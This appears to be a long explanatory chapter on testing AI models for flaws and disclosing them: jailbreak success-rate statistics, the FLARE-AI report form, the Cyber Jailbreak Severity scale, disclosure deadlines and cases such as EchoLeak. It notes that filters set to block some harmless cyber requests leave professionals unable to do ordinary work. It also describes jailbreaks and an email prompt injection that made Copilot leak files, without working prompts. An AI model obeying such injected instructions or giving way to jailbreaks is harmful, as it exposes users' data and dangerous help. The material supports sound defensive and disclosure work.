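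Searching for a good prompt can also inflate the measured success rate. If a tester tries 100 prompts 20 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 5 per cent, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one prompt succeeds four times or more. Reporting only that prompt's results would give a rate of at least 20 per cent. To avoid this, the tester can choose the most promising prompt, run it again, and calculate the rate from the new attempts only.

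A comparison can help find the cause. Suppose the doctor's note in the test gives the dose as "5.0 mg", and the tester repeats the 200 attempts with "5 mg" and gets no wrong doses. If the notation made no difference, each of the 18 wrong doses would be equally likely to appear in either batch. The chance of all 18 appearing in the first batch would then be less than one in 260,000, so the decimal point is almost certainly involved.

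Even a jailbreak with a modest success rate can be useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. If it works on 9 per cent of independent attempts, it has about an 85 per cent chance of working at least once in 20. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak attack succeeds within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures were 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 would be about 69 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon and 25 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the model's owner may close the attacker's account before the twentieth. Even so, a report that gives only a success rate should say that the rate is per attempt.

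### Testing again after a fix

Suppose the owner changes how the product formats numbers, and the tester sends the original question another 300 times without getting a wrong dose. If the true rate of wrong doses were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below about 1 per cent. In general, if the flaw doesn't appear in n attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/n. The Wilson interval also allows for error in the other direction, which raises its upper end to 1.3 per cent, so the tester should name the method used.

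A short retest can be misleading. If the error rate were still 9 per cent, the tester would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting 20 correct answers in a row. A limit of 1 per cent does not make the chatbot safe, because it could still give up to 100 wrong doses a day if hospitals sent it 10,000 such notes daily.

The retest should also include harmless requests, since an owner can stop almost any jailbreak by making the model refuse nearly everything. Anthropic says it deliberately set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and gave the model a wider "safety margin" than earlier models. A tester who reports only the blocked attacks would miss that the filters now also prevent some professionals from doing their ordinary work.

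All these figures describe only the attempts the tester made. This matters little for the dosing flaw, because doctors will not reword their notes to defeat the fix. But someone who wants cyberattack instructions will change the prompt when the old one stops working. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter blocked the jailbreak that had led to Fable 5's suspension "in over 99% of cases", but that figure covers only the reported technique.

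*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts by January 2026, over more than 1,700 hours of testing, without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. If those had been independent repetitions of a single attack, the 3/n rule would put its success rate below 0.002 per cent. The next month UK AISI developed a stronger kind of attack, which improves itself step by step using only the model's responses. When Anthropic later released Fable 5, it reported that UK AISI had found a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer tasks by agents within days. The January count fairly reflected the attacks known at the time, but to learn how a repaired system handles new attacks, its owner has to let testers devise them, as OpenAI did with UK AISI.

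### A standard form for flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard report for flaws in AI models. The report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy the behaviour violates. Tags help the owner decide what to deal with first. The team of 34 people from 24 organisations borrowed much of this format from software security and added a measure of how often the bad output appears.

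*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) calls for testers to be able to report anonymously and still answer the owner's questions while the owner reproduces the flaw, which an ordinary company email address does not allow. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone the flaw affects. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre said that people either emailed developers about flaws and heard nothing more, or shamed the companies on social media, and that neither approach ensured a repair.

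FLARE-AI, which several of the same people released in the summer of 2026, turns the proposal into an online form. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems. Some belonged to AI companies, some to security bodies such as CERT/CC, and others to public databases of AI failures. They found five problems:

| Problem | What the survey found | FLARE-AI's answer |
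|---|---|---|
| Testers can't find the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and fewer still knew about the security bodies | A page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories clash | Some forms accept only vulnerabilities or only incidents, and each sorts harms differently | Accepts any kind of flaw and sorts reports with a few yes-or-no questions |
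| Forms ask for too much or too little | Total fields ranged from 7 to 53, and most forms did not ask separately for version and access route | Six required fields and a longer optional path |
| Recipients rarely share reports | Four of the 12 systems had no process for coordinating with other organisations | One report that the tester can send to several recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only one form gave guidance on sexual images of children | Directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material |

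The team also consulted 49 experts. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of harm and the time. The optional path has up to 30 fields, but the form shows only the relevant ones. For instance, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if the reporter thinks somebody could exploit the flaw on purpose.

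The number of attempts and successes is among the optional details, so a tester can submit a complete report without saying how often the flaw appeared. Making these figures optional is sensible for a patient who has seen one alarming answer, but a professional tester should always include them.

The paper's own sample report also suggests that a form cannot guarantee accuracy. It describes how Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but it lists the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo. It classifies the extraction as a real-world incident, although the team had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data. It gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which an engineer cannot check. The sample is only meant to illustrate the format, but an owner who received it would have to ask which models were affected.

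FLARE-AI produces a file that both people and software can read. If the tester names a model, the form suggests its developer and suitable coordinators and databases as recipients. The tester chooses which of them should get the report, and can also download the file and send it themselves. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

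Most of this delivery system did not yet work when the demonstration launched on 1 July 2026. Testers could fill in the form, download the report and see a list of suggested recipients, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Carnegie Mellon announced the connection to CERT/CC that month. Testers should therefore confirm that each recipient has the report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their trials with security researchers, who used early versions to report flaws they had already found, mainly uncovered confusing terms and missing options.

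### A sample report

In the fictitious report below, the auditor's contract covers a test copy of the medical chatbot. The first six rows correspond to FLARE-AI's required fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Contracted auditor, reference A-17 |
| System | Example Health DoseChat 3.1, on the test server, through the programming interface, from the UK |
| Type of flaw | Safety flaw that needs no attacker; no known injuries |
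| Description | When a doctor's note gives a dose as "5.0 mg", the chatbot sometimes tells the patient to take 50 mg. It should repeat the dose in the note. |
| Possible harm | Overdose |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 10:00–10:45 UTC |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, standard system prompt, drug database connected, new chat for every attempt |
| Steps to reproduce | Load test note 12 (an invented patient), send the question in the encrypted file, and read the dose in the answer |
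| Frequency | 18 wrong doses in 200 attempts, or 9% (95% Wilson interval 5.8% to 13.8%). With "5 mg" in the note, none in 200. |
| Suspected cause | The model misreads the decimal point. The auditor has not examined its internal activity. |
| Other systems | Not tested, because the contract covers only DoseChat. Other products that read such notes may share the flaw. |
| Evidence | All 400 answers, with times and settings, in the encrypted file |
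| Removed from this copy | The drug's name, the exact question and the full answers |
| Publication | Not public. The auditor would like to agree a date with the owner. |

The owner's engineers need the encrypted file to reproduce the flaw, but a manager or coordinator can judge its urgency without it. Leaving out the drug's name makes the summary less useful to someone who wants to trick a patient into an overdose. For a jailbreak, the tester would remove the working prompt and the dangerous answers, but keep the general subject of the requests, the number of attempts and the reason for judging the answers dangerous. FLARE-AI is similarly designed to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

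The entries for the suspected cause and other systems separate what the auditor found from what the auditor suspects. An owner who mistakes a guess for a finding may repair the wrong part of the product.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

An owner with a hundred reports also has to decide which to deal with first. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

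The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches a cybersecurity expert's work or greatly speeds up such an expert. The score falls if much of the output is useless and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the rest.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
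- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to carrying out an attack. The skill in question is skill at using language models, because capability gain already covers expertise in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It scores the maximum if the technique is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work.

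The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the grader can then raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include that the flaw will take a long time to fix or that it becomes more dangerous in combination with others. A single output can also justify raising the level if it is dangerous enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which is software that many programs use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10 per cent of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021.

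If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, they would have gained a way into a vast number of systems, and the jailbreak could have rated as critical. The same jailbreak today would give an attacker nothing, because the vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain has fallen to zero, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

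The rule stops owners from treating every forbidden answer as an emergency, but it makes the grade depend on which tools the grader thinks attackers already have. Anthropic's list includes scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include other companies' models. If a competitor's model gives the same help without a jailbreak, the gain from jailbreaking a better-protected model is small. That conclusion may be reasonable, but an owner could also use it to explain away a failure of its safeguards. The grader should therefore name the tools used for comparison and state when the comparison was made.

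Adding the scores also hides differences. A technique that gives a small advantage to thousands of novices may get the same total as one that gives a large advantage to a few experts, although the two call for different responses. The owner should therefore publish the four scores along with the level. Breadth counts tasks and targets, not models, so a jailbreak that works on six companies' products earns no extra points on that axis. An earlier scheme, *Jailbreak Evaluation* by Mozilla's AI bounty programme 0DIN, makes the jailbreak's reach across models one of its three main dimensions.

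### How it differs from CVSS

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the CJS scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Software companies have long used CVSS to rank vulnerabilities. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, owns it. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and ProperSky gives the bands as low (up to 3.9), medium (up to 6.9), high (up to 8.9) and critical (from 9.0).

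Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 in December 2021, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021), and IBM still lists it at 10. The zero on the CJS scale is consistent with this because that scale rates what the jailbroken model adds to the danger, while CVSS rates the danger of the vulnerability to a system that has it. An unpatched server is in as much danger as ever. Users can adjust a CVSS score for factors such as whether working attack code exists, but the main score rates the vulnerability itself.

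CVSS suits some flaws in AI products. If a stranger can make the medical chatbot reveal a patient's messages, the grader can rate the loss of confidentiality much as they would for any other software. The wrong dose is harder to rate, because the main score measures damage to a system, not injury to a patient. The bug bounty company Intigriti argues that CVSS remains the right tool for many AI security findings, but that safety findings need scores based on what could happen to a particular customer. Intigriti may benefit from such tailored work, but the dosing flaw supports its argument, because the same wrong answer is far more serious in a hospital than in a quiz for medical students.

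The CJS scale doesn't apply to the wrong dose either, since it covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks. The auditor would have to explain the severity in words, using the measured rate, the number of patients exposed and the likely injury.

### Who should grade

Owners currently grade most jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a flaw one developer considers extremely serious "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". They also think developers have a reason to grade low to protect their reputations. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that developers listen but dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

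Testers also have an incentive to grade flaws highly, because a higher grade can bring a larger bounty or more attention. They may also not know about monitoring that would have caught a real attacker, so a lower grade from the owner doesn't prove bad faith. But if the owner explains neither its rules nor its reasons, an outsider can't tell a well-informed correction from a self-serving one.

Anthropic wants a common scale so that developers and governments can discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. They had none in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to create similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

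It still matters who applies a common scale, because two graders can agree on the four axes and disagree about whether a model's output would help an expert. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system covering capability gain, scope and ease of use. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies whose models would be graded also have a large part in writing the rules.

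Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let owners keep grading flaws for now, under stricter conditions. Each owner would publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and testers could appeal to an independent expert. The owner could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Eventually the neutral clearinghouse they propose would do the grading with help from specialists, and publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

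The DEF CON security conference hosted a small trial of independent adjudication in 2024. Participants tested a model against a written statement of its purpose and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider this evidence that such a process can work on a large scale. But it was a single event, and a panel for commercial products would also need the owners to accept decisions that might embarrass them.

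CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and grade it on four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether it works only for single questions or also in long conversations and for agents that carry out tasks. Depth is a useful addition because an agent that completes an attack is more dangerous than a chatbot that answers one question about it.

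Government graders could use classified knowledge to judge capability gain, and could test several companies' models under the same conditions. But the public might not be able to check a grade that relied on secret evidence, and a government in a dispute with a company would have its own reasons to grade high or low. CNAS's proposal is about jailbreaks that threaten national security, so a flaw such as a chatbot giving women worse advice would still need another grader.

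Outsiders can compare safeguards without waiting for any of these bodies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is a helpful measure because it accounts for repeated attempts, though it will fall as attackers find better methods. Gray Swan's comparison covers 54 models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents others from repeating the tests exactly.

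It may be best to separate measuring a flaw from grading its severity. An owner and a tester who use the same model version, settings and definition of success should get similar success rates, and a third person can repeat the test if they don't. Grading severity takes more judgement, so an independent grader matters most there. Until one exists, a tester can propose a grade, give the reasons for each score, and ask the owner which scores it disputes.

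## Telling the owners, setting a deadline and publishing

The auditor of the medical chatbot knows whom to tell about the wrong doses because their contract lists a contact person. An outside tester has to find the right person at the company, and sometimes at several other companies, before anyone can agree on how long to keep the flaw secret.

### Finding a channel

A tester looking for a contact should first check the owner's security.txt file. In April 2025 OpenAI's file listed a page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, an email address and a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message so that only OpenAI can read it. The tester should also read the owner's disclosure policy, because a security team may not deal with flaws in a model's answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems, so it suits a report of a leak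 of another user's messages much better than a report of a wrong dose in a model's answer.

A report sent through a company's official channel may go unanswered. Dave Kuszmar found a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak, nicknamed Time Bandit, and contacted OpenAI soon afterwards. Heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the company referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, that the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest, and that another attempt with the news site BleepingComputer also failed. Kuszmar then went to CERT/CC, which reproduced the jailbreak and reached OpenAI. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) gives 16 December 2024 as the date it notified the company. OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak by the time CERT/CC published 45 days later, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for the report.

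### Sending the report and getting an answer

In the first message, the tester should name the product and the general type of flaw, say how serious it seems, and ask for a secure way to send the evidence. The message shouldn't contain a working jailbreak, because a support address may forward it to many people and keep copies for years. The tester can then upload the full report to the owner's bounty platform, or encrypt it with a key from the owner's website.

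The message should also give the date on which the tester intends to publish, so that the owner has time to act before then. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises a good-faith effort to tell vendors about publication plans in advance, and a tester should do the same.

An automated reply shows only that the address works. The tester needs confirmation from a person who has opened the evidence, and a reference number for later messages. If nobody replies, the tester can try another contact at the company and then a coordinator. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it waits 30 days for a response before it turns to a coordinator. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will aim for 15 days. An outside tester could reasonably use the same limit.

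Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some owners stay silent for legal reasons. They cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. Their explanation is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that a company ignored a report for that reason. If a tester reports through a coordinator, there is a dated record of the report even if the owner never answers.

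### Warning other owners

Suppose a jailbreak works on an OpenAI model and the tester suspects that it also works on models from Google and Mistral. The tester can warn both companies without trying it on their models, as long as the report says that it hasn't been tested on them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* permits this when Transluce reasonably believes that a security vulnerability may transfer to other models. Transluce may also warn platforms that host the affected models.

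An NDA like those used in the biological-risk bounties can let the first owner decide whether its competitors hear about a jailbreak. That owner may have good security reasons to wait, but it has little commercial reason to protect a competitor's users. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of an NDA before they report a vulnerability. The safest course is to warn the other owners before accepting any terms. Transluce says a binding agreement may stop it from following its own policy, in which case it will try to respect the policy's spirit.

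Owners can also warn one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which is some evidence that the agreement has had practical results.

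But the Forum had only six members in June 2026, when its executive director listed them for a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A tester who relies on the Forum to pass on a warning will not reach SpaceXAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, and cannot check whether the first owner shared the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

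### CERT/CC's route through VINCE

CERT/CC accepts reports from anyone through VINCE, its online coordination platform. It may decline a case if the flaw is minor or if CERT/CC has little to add. If it accepts, it contacts the owners, who log in to VINCE to read the report. If they reply, CERT/CC helps them develop and test a fix. It also helps notify other companies that depend on the product. It usually publishes a note 45 days after it first tries to contact the owners.

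Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team will review the reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, and arrange disclosure with affected developers if the flaw warrants it. Other people may see a report before publication, because CERT/CC shares information with trusted experts, its sponsors, critical infrastructure sites it believes to be at risk, and vendors whose products may turn out not to be vulnerable.

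In spring 2025 CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked, with almost identical wording, on many companies' products. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, according to its report *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It published the report on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

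CERT/CC's note says that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The entries for the other six companies say that CERT/CC had received no statement. The note also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft. CERT/CC could warn the owners and set a date but couldn't make them answer, so readers can't tell from the note which products were safe by the time it appeared.

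### The proposed clearinghouse and its costs

Besides grading jailbreaks, the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports all year and check who the reporters were. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under one limited embargo. Developers could use it to share data for training their filters. Once the embargo ended, the reporter would receive public credit and a bounty funded by the participating companies.

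The bounties alone could be expensive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If the clearinghouse paid OpenAI's current biological-risk reward of $50,000 for each of 100 jailbreaks a year, it would spend $5 million annually before hiring anyone. Many would be variants of one another, so the clearinghouse would need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same flaw.

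It would also need experts in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and very good security, since a thief could find working jailbreaks for every major model in one place. If developers provided most of the funding, they might press for lenient grades or longer embargoes. A common embargo would cause disputes even without such pressure, because a company that fixes the flaw in a week would have to stay quiet until its slowest competitor has fixed it too.

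CERT/CC already has the platform and decades of experience with disputes between vendors, so expanding its work would avoid some of these costs. It would still need money for bounties and specialists who can judge instructions for a weapon.

### Choosing a deadline

An embargo needs an end date, or the owner can postpone the repair indefinitely. In software the usual limit is 90 days. Under the "90+30" policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix (Willis, 2025). Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows the rule still in use, with a deadline of 28 January 2027 for a flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

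Users of a hosted model don't have to install fixes, which is a good reason to set a shorter deadline for disclosure for AI products than for phones. In August 2026 Transluce set a 60-day deadline for security vulnerabilities in publicly available AI systems. It will generally wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline it adopted in 2000, though it may negotiate another date.

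Anthropic's new limits are shorter still, but they apply to vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' software, largely by using Claude, and not to flaws in AI models. For vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity, and after 45 days otherwise. A separate policy covers outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own systems.

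OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which also concerns other organisations' software, sets no timetable. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may go ahead without it if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Suppose a software bug in the medical chatbot lets a stranger read a patient's messages, and a tester reports it on 4 January 2027. The table shows when the details would become public under each rule. Anthropic's rule would apply only if Anthropic had found the bug in another company's software.

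| Rule | If the owner never fixes it | If the owner fixes it on 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious software flaws | 3 February | Some details once the fix is out; full technical details about 3 March |
| CERT/CC | 18 February | 18 February, unless CERT/CC agrees to another date |
| Transluce | 5 March | No later than 5 March |
| Project Zero, 90+30 | 4 April | 3 March |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets an owner that is making progress ask for another 14 days, until 17 February. If attackers were already reading patients' messages, Anthropic would aim to publish after seven days, on 11 January, with a possible seven-day extension.

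Anthropic gives two reasons for moving away from a 90-day deadline. AI can now help write fixes, so repairs needn't take as long. And if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the bug may not stay secret for three months. The risk of rediscovery applies at least as strongly to jailbreaks, since UK AISI has often found universal ones within hours. The argument about faster repairs applies less well when the owner has to retrain the model.

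Shorter deadlines also work only if somebody is available to make the repair. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12 per cent. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without saying so. Even so, many volunteer maintainers clearly have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic also admits that it has not published some serious flaws that are past its existing 90-day deadline, and it has given their maintainers 30 more days.

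For a hosted model, 45 or 60 days seems a sensible default deadline. The owner should be able to get an extension only by showing what it has done so far, such as adding a filter while it continues to retrain the model.

### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Transluce applies its 60-day limit only to what it calls security vulnerabilities. These are reproducible flaws that are widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious people could soon exploit to do concrete harm, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. Most are conventional security holes, but a few are severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks.

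Transluce treats most other problems as behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. It decides case by case whether to warn the owner before publishing these. It considers whether the owner could fix the flaw and probably would during the notice period, and whether keeping it secret in the meantime would help or harm the public.

The distinction makes sense because an embargo protects people by keeping information from attackers. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user's delusions, attackers gain little from reading about it, and the owner may not know how to correct the behaviour within 60 days. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would benefit from knowing about the problem immediately.

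The dosing flaw doesn't fit either treatment perfectly. It needs no attacker, so it is a behavioural flaw under Transluce's definition, but the owner might fix it quickly by changing how the product formats numbers. A tester should tell the owner at once and allow a few days. If the chatbot still gives wrong doses after that, hospitals need a warning, because their staff can check every dose against the original note.

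Transluce's main definition of a security vulnerability excludes flaws that have no feasible fix, which weakens the owner's claim to advance notice of them. This is reasonable when a model flatters its users but could be dangerous for a jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop. Transluce addresses this danger with an exception that lets it withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

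Another exception allows Transluce to publish without first warning an owner that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives owners a reason to treat testers fairly. But if Transluce published a serious security hole without notice, much of the risk would fall on the owner's users, who had no say in how the company treated researchers. It would be better to warn such an owner through a coordinator, which can keep the tester's name out of the report.

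### Checking the fix

The owner should tell the tester when a fix is live. The tester can then repeat the original measurement and try close variants, making enough attempts to detect a lower failure rate. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, shows why retesting matters. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and then discovered related security problems in May.

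An owner that sees the exact test prompts may block only those. Transluce therefore sometimes withholds a few of its attack prompts and uses them later to check whether the owner has repaired the wider flaw. This is fair if the owner receives enough examples to reproduce the problem.

If a retest shows that the flaw remains at the deadline, the tester should tell the owner the result, then publish and state clearly that the product is still vulnerable. The tester may then need to leave out more of the technical detail.

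### When to publish and what to leave out

Early publication is most useful when people can protect themselves and attackers would learn little. The wrong-dose flaw meets both conditions. Early publication also makes sense when attackers already have the technique, because secrecy then mainly keeps victims uninformed.

EchoLeak was a much better case for waiting to publish. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and when Copilot later read the email, it would leak confidential files without the employee clicking anything. The flaw had to be fixed on Microsoft's servers, which only Microsoft could do, and if the method had been published before then, anyone able to send an email could have used it.

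Customers might still have wanted to know that a serious problem existed, so that they could limit Copilot's access to outside email. Project Zero has given this kind of notice since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis argues that this alerts companies that build on the product without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw. He accepts that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products no other companies build on. An AI owner that supplies its model to hundreds of other businesses is the kind of vendor for which Project Zero designed the announcement.

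The final publication should identify the product and version, explain the harm, and give the measured success rate, the date of each step and the result of the retest. Like the redacted copy of the auditor's report, it should leave out dangerous answers, any patients' data and, normally, the complete working prompt. CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks described the general approach without giving complete prompts. For jailbreaks that yield instructions for weapons, it may be unsafe to publish even the general approach.

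Withholding evidence makes a finding harder to check. A tester can reduce this problem by giving the full record to the owner and to an independent expert, who can confirm the result publicly. The tester should state in the publication what they removed and why.

### Open-weight models

The tester should tell the developer of an open-weight model about a flaw even though flawed copies stay in circulation after an embargo, because the developer may be able to correct the next version. The hosting platforms and the larger businesses that run the model also need to know.

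Transluce mentions open-weight models specifically in its exception for hazardous information. If a jailbreak makes such a model give instructions for a biological weapon, the working prompt should probably stay private permanently. Secrecy has limited value, though, because people who run the model on their own computers can search for jailbreaks without an owner watching their accounts, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing that the safeguards fail, and how often, gives these people little help and lets a hospital or school decide whether to use the model.

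Ordinary behavioural flaws call for more openness. If an open model gives women worse medical advice than men, the businesses that use it need the test questions to check their own versions, and those questions are of little use to an attacker.

### How six reports turned out

In the best-known early case, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in July 2023 that an odd prompt made ChatGPT output passages of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. The time between telling the owner and publishing has varied a good deal in later cases.

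| Flaw | Owner told | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data | 30 August 2023 | No public date | 28 November 2023 |
| Time Bandit, ChatGPT-4o | 16 December 2024 | By 30 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| Two jailbreaks shared by several models | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | Some services changed; no dates | 25 April 2025 |
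| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | After 3 September 2025 |
| Universal jailbreak, xAI | October 2025 | Unknown | Existence only, August 2026 |

Aim Security found EchoLeak after about three months of reverse engineering Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the dates of the repair and report that Microsoft had no evidence of attacks on customers. Even a 90-day limit would have expired by 1 May, before Microsoft finished the repair, so a strict deadline would have exposed its customers.

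Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the repair took unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about a new type of flaw. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing, and hoped the report would make other vendors with similar weaknesses "wake up". But those vendors' customers may have been exposed throughout the embargo. A coordinator could have warned the vendors privately in January.

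ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, which the security firm Radware (2025) reported to OpenAI. The timeline in Paganini's *ShadowLeak* shows that Radware sent an improved version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September, 77 days after receiving it. Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked, according to SecurityWeek. Under Transluce's 60-day rule, Radware could have published on 17 August, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw but before it had said so.

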